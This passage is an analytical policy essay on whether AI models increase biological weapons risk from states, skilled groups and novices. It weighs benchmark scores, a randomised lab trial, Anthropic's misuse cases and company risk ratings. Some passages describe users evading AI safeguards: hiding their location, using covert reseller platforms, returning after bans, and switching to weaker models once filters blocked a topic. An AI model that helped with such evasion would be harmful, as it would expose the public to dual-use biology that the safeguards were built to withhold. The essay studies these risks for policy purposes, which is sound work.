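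This reasoning can justify almost any alarm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people also comes to 1,000 expected deaths, and it is very hard to prove that the real chance is only one in a billion. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger promises to return with an enormous reward if a man hands over his wallet. The man does so because he can't be completely sure that the mugger is lying.

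Governments have made a similar mistake. Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, reportedly said after the September 2001 attacks that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, America had to respond as if it were certain. Bergen argues that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction preoccupied the administration so much that it went to war in Iraq. Even a less harmful mistake takes up attention. *AI and Biorisk*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that focusing only on AI could distract people from older gaps in biosecurity.

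Bergen answers that this alarm is different because it comes from the leaders of the AI industry, not from politicians. That is only weak support, because those leaders know their models well but have no special knowledge of terrorists, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a kind of advertisement for it. The warning still carries some weight because it invites regulation, which most companies would rather avoid.

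A better reply is that Cheney's rule is different reasoning because it ignores the probability. Someone who treats 1 per cent as 1 per cent will support modest precautions and reject ruinous ones. Researchers can also test steps in the argument about AI, unlike the mugger's promise. If beginners with the best available model kept failing at basic laboratory work, people who hold this view ought to lower their estimate. By September 2026, officials had at least stopped treating the possibility of an AI-enabled attack as mere speculation. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that AI developers and government testing institutes, including AISI, now treat it as a credible concern, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about such an attack.

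This reply works only for people willing to say what would change their minds. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, came close to doing so four days before McCallum spoke, when he called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. If officials choose a trigger in advance, they are obliged to act when a model crosses it, and it is harder to demand drastic measures when none has. Estimates of the size of the harm need as much care as estimates of its probability. In Kaelber and Wiley's podcast *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), the virologist Jason Kaelber argues that the danger is real but does not threaten civilisation. If he is right, the expected harm is much smaller than the most frightening versions of the argument assume, though it could still be large enough to justify precautions.

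## The case that states and skilled groups are the nearer danger

In the *Guardian*'s explainer, Filippa Lentzos said that the more immediate concern was well-resourced groups and states. Constantin quotes her as saying that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it. A state laboratory can use a better design or a faster analysis because it already has trained staff, equipment and materials, which someone working alone with a chatbot still lacks.

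The virologist Jason Kaelber made a related argument six days before the speech. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes a small biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the shell of a harmless virus to carry gene therapy to patients. He thinks work on this scale, which could also be done on a more dangerous virus, is easily within reach of states, companies and even some university laboratories.

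### Who gains most from better designs

Kaelber says that when scientists ask a biological design tool for a protein that binds to a certain target, most of the benefit of recent AI is that a larger share of the suggestions work in real life. He puts the best success rate at about one in a thousand in 2022 and one in two in 2025.

Suppose a small team can test 20 designs a month and a state laboratory can test 1,000 (both numbers are invented). At the 2022 rate, the small team would wait 50 months on average for its first success, while the state laboratory would average one a month. At the 2025 rate, the small team would average ten successes a month and the state laboratory 500. A person who can't test any designs would have no successes at either rate.

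This fits Lentzos's point about amplification, since AI does nothing here for the person without a laboratory. But it also suggests that states may not be the ones AI helps most. Both laboratories improve 500-fold, but only the state could in practice do the work in 2022. Kaelber expects the necessary team size to keep falling. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), a former official similarly says that AI gives people with "some limited experience" a better chance of success in their experiments. A sect with a few science graduates, which is neither a state nor a novice, would fit that description.

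Binding to a target is much easier than making a weapon, so the 500-fold figure shouldn't be applied to weapons. Kaelber himself says that AI can't invent a virus from nothing, and that anyone making one would still need supplies from the biology industry. He also says that some biologists, including some who have designed synthetic viruses, dismiss the danger. The most sceptical view he describes is that virus design is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do, and that even a state would struggle to assemble enough of those humans. If that is right, the states Lentzos points to would also gain little from AI. Kaelber rejects this view because AI tools already beat experts at certain narrow design tasks.

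### What governments say about state programmes

Lentzos's argument matters more if some states are already working on biological weapons. In its annual report on arms control treaties, published in April 2025 and covering 2024, the US State Department (2025) judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The department says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and points to continuing renovations at a military institute that once worked on weapons. It assesses that North Korea has had some capability since at least the 1960s.

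The department is less definite about Iran and China. It believes Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but doesn't know whether the leadership has ordered anyone to keep that option open. It says China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s and has not shown that it eliminated the programme. It is also concerned about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions.

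The department mentions AI only in its entry on China, which it says "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons. This is a weak claim, since any country with biologists and internet access could probably do the same. The Washington Times (2025) turned it into a much stronger one, reporting that China's military "is using" AI in such work.

All four governments deny having biological weapons programmes. Russia has accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies. China says it has always kept to the treaty and has never developed such weapons. North Korea has said that as a member of the treaty it opposes making or possessing them, and Iran says it opposes all weapons of mass destruction. No government today admits to having or seeking biological weapons, according to the encyclopaedia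 article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

A denial is poor evidence, because innocent and guilty governments would both issue one. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and ran a huge secret programme anyway, which President Yeltsin confirmed only in 1992. On the other hand, the American assessment comes from a rival government that keeps some of its evidence classified, and the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The treaty has no inspectors to settle the matter. The case against Russia, at least, is stronger than a bare accusation, because it also rests on the admitted Soviet programme and visible building work. Neither shows whether AI has improved the alleged current programme.

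### Anthropic's five cases

The best public evidence that scientists with state connections want AI's help comes from Anthropic's September threat assessment, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all five biological cases, the users were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and they or the services they used hid their location.

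The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could help a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit some of the project's written results, which emphasised what the altered virus had lost rather than what it had gained. Anthropic infers that the scientists had moved past the proposal stage.

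In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also show someone how to create one. The researcher hid their identity and location. Anthropic's filters blocked the subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The plan was at a very early stage, but the research group probably had samples of the virus.

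The account in the third case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One customer used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The model helped because the stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge would be useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one.

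The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher, working in a state-supported programme, built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving on them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the system could also produce something harmful. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic designed its filter to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to assess what specialists intend to do with new molecules, so it let most of this work through.

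Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions. It said the users were working scientists and did not claim that any of them meant harm. The scientists may not know what their sponsors intend. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason not to treat a scientist's innocence as proof that the government is innocent too. But it also means that almost any state-funded biology can look suspicious, and that suspicion is very hard to disprove.

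Some of the reporting was less careful. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* opened by saying that the company had disrupted "several potential plots". The word "plots" implies a plan to hurt someone, but the article also reported that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody was announcing "in a comic book kind of way" that they wanted to kill everybody.

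Outsiders can't check any of this. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps saying things that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic withheld the details anyone would need to look for the laboratories. The conclusion also serves Anthropic's interests, since it wants to offer its most powerful biological tools only to vetted users. But a company trying to flatter itself would probably have left out that a banned operator returned within days and that its models helped in every case.

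The cases are also a small selection. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

They support Lentzos on one point, that trained people with state connections value AI enough to make an effort to get it. They show much less clearly how much AI adds to those people's expertise. Much of the help was with writing and planning, and help with a grant application, for example, saves a scientist time but doesn't replace the experiments. Anthropic does say that in some dual-use cases Claude gave "true research assistance and acceleration", but it published no measurement of the effect.

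Anthropic's records are also unlikely to include the most serious state programmes. A government with a secret weapons laboratory could run a model on its own computers, so it would be careless to type its plans into an American company's product. One Chinese user in the same document, who was working on electronic warfare, was already running a local model alongside Claude. We may therefore learn more from the five cases about scientists on the edges of state research than about any weapons programme.

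### Viruses designed with AI

The clearest demonstration that AI can extend what specialists do came from Stanford, where researchers used a biological design tool called Evo to propose new versions of a well-studied virus that infects only bacteria. Futurism reports that in the early results, released in 2025, they made and tested 302 candidates, and 16 worked. Some killed the bacteria better than the natural virus does. *Science* published the research in August 2026, and Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) called it the first use of AI to create an organism never seen in nature.

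The viruses were more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones, according to Scientific American, so the result is compatible with Kaelber's view that AI can't yet invent a virus from nothing. Guerra, who works on biosecurity, was more impressed and wrote that trained models can now design viruses at least as well as nature. That is defensible for the 16 designs that worked, but the other 286 failed. The model couldn't be used to separate the good designs from the bad, so people had to test them in a laboratory.

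Experts were needed at nearly every stage. They chose a well-understood virus, prepared the model, decided which designs were worth making, then made and tested them. Axios described the "huge amount of manual lab work" as a barrier to any plan for a weapon.

The team hoped for medical uses. Viruses of this kind might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. To guard against misuse, the researchers used a model that had not been trained on viruses that infect animals or plants. They also checked that their designs contained no sequences from viruses known to infect humans or plants, according to the science writer Philip Ball.

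Critics mostly accept that this experiment was safe but worry about the next one. Scientific American pointed out that the precautions were largely voluntary. Two commentators quoted by Futurism asked what would stop other people from building a similar model without those precautions. The main obstacle now is probably the expertise required, which would stop a lone terrorist but not a government with its own virologists and computers. This evidence favors Lentzos's view of who could use such tools first.

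This result is a long way from a weapon, even for a government. The Stanford team could test whether a design worked by adding it to a dish of bacteria. Nobody can test in the same way whether a new virus would spread among people, so a state that designed one would be unsure whether it worked.

### Would a state want such a weapon?

The best objection to treating states as the nearer danger is that AI could greatly improve a state's ability to make a weapon it has no sensible reason to use. A state can't control a contagious disease once it is released. The disease might reach the state's own population, and if the victims traced it to its source, they could retaliate with full force. A government also has plenty of other ways to kill people.

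The objection is strongest for diseases that spread between people and much weaker for toxins and non-contagious diseases, which a state could use against a chosen victim. Two of Anthropic's five cases involved toxins. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, notes that European governments at the Munich Security Conference reported the use of a rare nerve toxin that comes from frogs. But such a poisoning kills a few people at most.

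States have also used weapons that experts considered nearly useless. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, an article about the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, Erath (2026) writes that these weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993. They were used despite the ban and a general view that they had little military value. Chemical weapons don't reproduce, so the comparison doesn't address the worry that a contagious disease could spread back to the attacker's own side. But it does show that we can't rely on governments to agree with outside experts about which weapons are useful. Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth the work of thousands of scientists.

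A government may also want a weapon without planning to use it. The US State Department counts a programme as offensive if its purpose is "use or potential use", so a programme that only keeps weapons in reserve still counts. In that case the nearer danger might be a laboratory accident or a staff member acting alone. The FBI concluded that a lone staff member sent the anthrax letters of 2001. AI could make both dangers more likely by increasing the amount of dangerous work a laboratory can do.

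The case that states are the nearer danger is therefore much stronger as a claim about capability than as a forecast of attacks. States can probably turn AI into new biological capability sooner than terrorists can. Whether they are also more likely to attack depends on their intentions and on how strongly deterrence and defence discourage them, which no test of an AI model can measure.

### Whose job is it to watch them?

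MI5 works mainly inside Britain, but a foreign state's biological weapons programme could still concern it. The programme may need British equipment or the knowledge of a scientist at a British university, and MI5 would be responsible for stopping an agent who came to get them, or one who came to poison somebody, as in Salisbury. According to Constantin, McCallum said that MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in the past decade.

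AITAC serves the whole government, so it should consider foreign laboratories even though MI5 officers will rarely investigate one. The UK government wrote in July 2026 that biological risks regularly top its National Risk Register, its list of the most serious dangers to the country. It added that preparing for them requires government, industry, universities and foreign partners to work together.

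Concentrating too much on states is risky, and American officials have made that mistake before. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, says that before September 2001 senior members of the Bush administration were so preoccupied with countries such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. Lentzos's ranking need not lead to the same mistake, because she compared two dangers without dismissing either. Small groups with a few trained members would be the easiest to overlook, because they have no embassy or military institute for a foreign intelligence service to watch. They also have more to gain from AI than beginners do.

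## Does AI help people without training do laboratory work?

If Filippa Lentzos is right that AI amplifies existing expertise, people who have none should gain little from it. Researchers can test this most easily by setting AI models exam-style questions. It takes more effort to have people write plans for an experiment and grade them, and much more to test beginners in a real laboratory with harmless materials. So far, the more realistic tests have shown weaker results. AI models beat experts on the questions and help beginners a good deal with the plans, but they made no clear difference in the only large laboratory trial.

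### Exam-style questions

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. It published its first overall results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report covers models released up to October 2025. One of its tests has more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on topics such as experimental design. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent. In 2022 the models scored about 40 per cent lower than these experts. They overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than them, which works out at roughly 61 per cent of the marks.

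AISI also tested models and experts on what to do when an experiment goes wrong. On the biology questions, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models a little over 80 per cent. AISI also asked questions about photographs of laboratory work, worded as a beginner might word them, and in mid-2025 models beat experts on these for the first time. A chatbot can therefore now do part of a supervisor's job, but a supervisor at the bench would also notice mistakes that a beginner would never think to photograph.

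AISI used other AI models to mark the troubleshooting answers, and it is still working on how to check those markers.

The best-known public exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers released in 2025. It covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and most of its questions include an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include all the true ones and only those. Guessing on a ten-statement question would succeed about once in a thousand tries, so the scores are better than they look.

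| Who answered | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Virologists without AI | 21.6% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra by itself, November 2026 | about 61% |

The groups didn't all answer the same questions, because the virologists worked within their own specialties, but the differences between the groups are too large for that to account for them. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model already outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists in early 2025.

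The last score in the table comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a version of the model with some safeguards switched off and did not count questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures what the model knows, and a member of the public would get less help from the model. The score was only about three percentage points higher than the previous model's, and the new model did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in the model's biological abilities.

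The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Across all the tasks, people with AI were about four times as accurate as people without it (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9 times). Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

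But the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some novices must have ignored good advice or not asked for it. And the group was probably better at using AI than most people, because a few had experience testing AI models or writing prompts.

Nearly 90 per cent of the participants also said they had little trouble getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They used mid-2025 models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so this finding is a poor guide to what today's safeguards would let through.

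A terrorist with no training could therefore get expert-level answers to many questions about biology, as the knowledge argument in the earlier section assumes. But he would have to know what to ask, whereas an exam supplies the questions. Real experiments are also messier than exams. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test built from raw laboratory data because existing tests tend to use tidy images chosen for scientific papers.

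### Written plans

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory task in virology. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9).

How much an odds ratio of 4.7 raises the success rate depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 10 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34 per cent with AI, which is 3.4 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 82 per cent, which is less than double. The effect is big in both cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation because even the bottom of the range is well above 1.

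Models can also write such plans by themselves. AISI grades these plans out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It had some of the plans tested in a laboratory to check its grades. Models first wrote feasible plans in late 2024, and they now write in seconds what would take an expert several hours.

The models still couldn't reliably complete one design task from start to finish, which was to find pieces of genetic information in online databases and combine them into a working design. They had become good at finding the pieces but struggled to combine them, for instance by putting them in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless thought that AI might cut the time this work takes from weeks to days. Specialists could benefit from that because they would spot and fix such mistakes, but beginners might not notice them.

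Anthropic has run planning trials with both kinds of user. Its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, which produced the "two and a half times" figure mentioned earlier, helped persuade the company to apply stricter precautions to the model, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such trials had typically involved only eight to ten people. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs. Those using its Mythos Preview model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully viable. So trained people gain as well, which fits Lentzos's view, but the AISI result is hard to reconcile with the idea that *only* trained people gain.

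A plan is closer to what a terrorist would need than an exam answer is, because a terrorist would have to work out the steps himself. But AISI's graders judged whether the instructions would work, not whether the person who wrote them could carry them out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks with harmless materials.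 Three of the tasks together simulated the process of making a virus.

The volunteers received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The researchers gave them a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some irrelevant, and let them try as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off. At the start, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released in August, when most of the trial was over.

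To reduce bias, the researchers registered their criteria for success in advance, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the AI companies set up. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

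Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who came to nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

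Both groups of volunteers named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. Over the eight weeks, the volunteers with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" the number of novices who completed the work, but brought a modest benefit. That is a fair reading of the results, though they don't rule out a smaller increase in the number who completed it.

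In the group without AI, five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks using search engines and videos. More than half of the group also managed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. AI added little in the trial, but that is less reassuring given how much some beginners could do without it.

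### Why the trial doesn't show that AI makes no difference

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have changed the result. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1 per cent, more than a third higher than that of the group without AI.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The result is "not significant" because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, but the interval also includes increases large enough to worry MI5 a great deal.

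The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. When the researchers planned it, they assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which was also too high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the actual completion rates so low, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had truly doubled the odds of success.

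The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is probably still the best guess available for the models of that time.

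If AI had multiplied the internet group's completion rate by 2.62, the upper limit of the estimate, about 17 per cent of the beginners using it would have finished the core tasks. That makes it hard to believe that a chatbot could turn most people into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. The result is less reassuring about a terrorist movement, which needs only one member to succeed.

The other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had ever done laboratory work, tried to get bacteria to make a harmless substance. The group with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ten people were too few to show much about the size of the effect.

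AISI reports from its internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These findings don't establish how much the model helped. We would need to know how many novices would have succeeded without it, and those who used it more may simply have tried harder. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more did no better on the cell task.

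The trial was also very different from a terrorist's situation, in ways that made the work easier for the volunteers in some respects and harder in others. They had a laboratory, supplies and models with the filters off, and half of them were studying biology or a related subject. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. A terrorist would have to arrange all this himself and keep it secret. But he could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask a friend for help, which the volunteers could not.

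### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

People who see tacit knowledge as the main obstacle took the trial as support for their view. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, challenged this interpretation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They read what the AI models had told the volunteers and found that much of it was wrong.

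They looked closely at one of the core tasks, in which volunteers had to choose the right materials from a list on a computer before starting the practical work. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as asking for materials, and the original trial counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task. This 21 per cent success rate for the practical work made it look as if most people had failed because they lacked skill.

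But many of the 56 had asked for several things, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the earlier figure.

The real rate for a typical beginner is probably lower than that. The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the others, and someone who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the practical work anyway. The finding still matters for the argument between Lentzos and those who fear beginners more, because improving a model can fix bad advice much more easily than it can make up for a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and cope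 better with badly written questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift.

That is a prediction from an organisation that campaigns for stronger precautions. A week earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio's own scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), had argued against relying on inexperience for protection. But the counts from the notebooks don't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk, and they are a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as permanent.

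### What the company ratings mean

AI companies have had to decide how dangerous their models are without waiting for better trials. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that OpenAI associates its "High" rating with helping novices. OpenAI's models were already approaching that rating in the spring. On 17 July, three weeks after the Active Site volunteers began their work, the company released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats it as High.

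OpenAI said at the time that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give meaningful help of this kind. The "High" rating was a precaution that triggered extra safeguards. It does not mean that the company had seen beginners succeed with the model's help.

The High label has also stayed the same while the models have changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol on 17 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for the next level up, called Critical. A model could improve a great deal within the High band and keep the same rating.

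*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, and recover from its own mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is more relevant to a state or a company than to someone working alone with basic equipment. OpenAI admits that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result, which makes the test hard to use for any decision.

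OpenAI also gave two experts on pandemics a version of the model without safeguards and asked them to test whether it would suggest new biological threats in response to simple, open-ended requests. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. McCallum had spoken of "existing or even new bioweapons", and this evidence suggests that even one of the best models of late 2026 is a poor source of ideas for new ones, at least for somebody who doesn't know what to ask. However, two experts could easily have missed something, and the test did not cover known weapons.

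AISI's newest published biology test, from October, is about a different route. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examined whether general AI agents can recreate specialist biological tools whose developers have published only part of the details. When SecureBio ran the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards removed, the rebuilt tools achieved between 78 and 107 per cent of the published performance. The ability to rebuild these tools would mainly help specialists.

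### Repeating the trial with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, so the strongest kind of evidence is also the most out of date. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a snapshot. Newer models score higher on exams and give better advice on at least some of the steps where the volunteers went wrong. Some of that improvement probably carries over into the laboratory. But models already scored above expert level on exams when the trial began, and those scores predicted poorly what beginners could do.

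A repeat would also have to be much bigger. The original researchers needed about 75 people in each group to detect the large effect they expected. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a true doubling of a 6.6 per cent completion rate would take about 350 people in each group for eight weeks. Giving fewer people more time might be cheaper, if more of them finished as a result. Models change every few months, so the next trial may also be out of date by the time its results appear.

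## Do skill, materials and delivery still stand in the way?

The Active Site volunteers worked in a laboratory that others had equipped and stocked, and they never had to use what they made. Their trial therefore tested know-how but not materials, equipment and delivery, the other barriers Lentzos listed. Constantin reports that she called information only one part of the problem. If she is right, even a beginner who learned a great deal from AI would still have most of the work to do.

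These barriers overlap, so it is hard to say which one matters most. A working biologist usually has a laboratory, suppliers and practical skill, while a beginner usually has none of them. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina thinks that AI mainly helps with knowledge, but that nobody knows how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is practical skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

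There is less public evidence about delivery than about the other barriers, because nobody could run an ethical trial of it. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says this operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with science degrees, but its biological weapons programme failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the programme the most extensive of any non-state group.

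The cult failed with biological weapons, but under the same leaders and with the same need for secrecy, it made the nerve agent that killed 14 people in Tokyo in 1995. Biological weapons therefore probably required something that money and science degrees didn't provide.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that intangible factors, such as how well knowledge spreads within an organisation, helped to hold Aum back, just as they held back larger government programmes. Secrecy makes it harder to share knowledge. Scientists in an ordinary laboratory watch one another work and ring former colleagues when they are stuck, but members of a secret group can't ask outsiders for help, and their leaders may keep them apart so that one arrest doesn't expose everyone.

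Any member of Aum might have been able to ask a chatbot for advice without telling an outsider. That seriously challenges the argument from secrecy, although a chatbot can't make members admit their failures to a leader who doesn't want to hear about them.

Even the nerve agent attack did less harm than the cult had planned. David Manheim, who founded a research group on large-scale risks, told Transformer that the cult's members hadn't worked out the delivery. The article suggests AI, which is already good at some kinds of logistics, might have helped them. Nobody can test that, but the possibility is a reason not to assume AI helps only with laboratory work.

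### The letters of 2001

The anthrax letters are almost the opposite case, because the FBI blamed a single army scientist. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right, he didn't need an organisation of his own, because his employer had openly provided the training and equipment that Aum had to put together in secret. He would have had little to learn from AI, and practical barriers did little to stop him because he had got past most of them through his job.

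The letters killed five people. Nobody knows whether the sender wanted to kill more, so the low death toll may not show that delivery is difficult even for an expert.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The article's example is a disgruntled virologist a few years out of a PhD, who with AI's help would be more likely to succeed than an untrained person. Such people seem to be very rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year, which would add up to almost 250,000 over 25 years, yet no biological attack in the country since the 2001 anthrax letters has killed as many people as they did. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

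The main protection against a biological attack by trained people is probably that hardly any of them want to carry one out. The practical barriers matter most for untrained people who do want to, so it matters whether AI is lowering those barriers.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument applies to more than secret groups. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she said the obstacle to making biological weapons is acquiring the necessary knowledge. Much of it is tacit, and scientists pass it on by working together. Even a thorough understanding of peaceful biology doesn't easily turn into the ability to make a weapon.

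She also said that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. In the Stanford virus project, for example, trained people had to find out which of the AI's designs worked.

Her argument has the advantage of drawing on evidence from inside real programmes. Scholars who reviewed her book on the subject for ISSF, a forum on international security, agreed that it significantly broadened policy-relevant research on the spread of weapons. But every programme she studied predated modern AI, and she gave the podcast interview before models began to outscore virologists on practical questions.

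Jia and colleagues at SecureBio object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Some of it is muscle memory, which people can often acquire fairly quickly with practice. Some is expert judgement, such as working out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has described before. They accept that the need for such judgement is a real barrier that often takes years to overcome. Other knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member.

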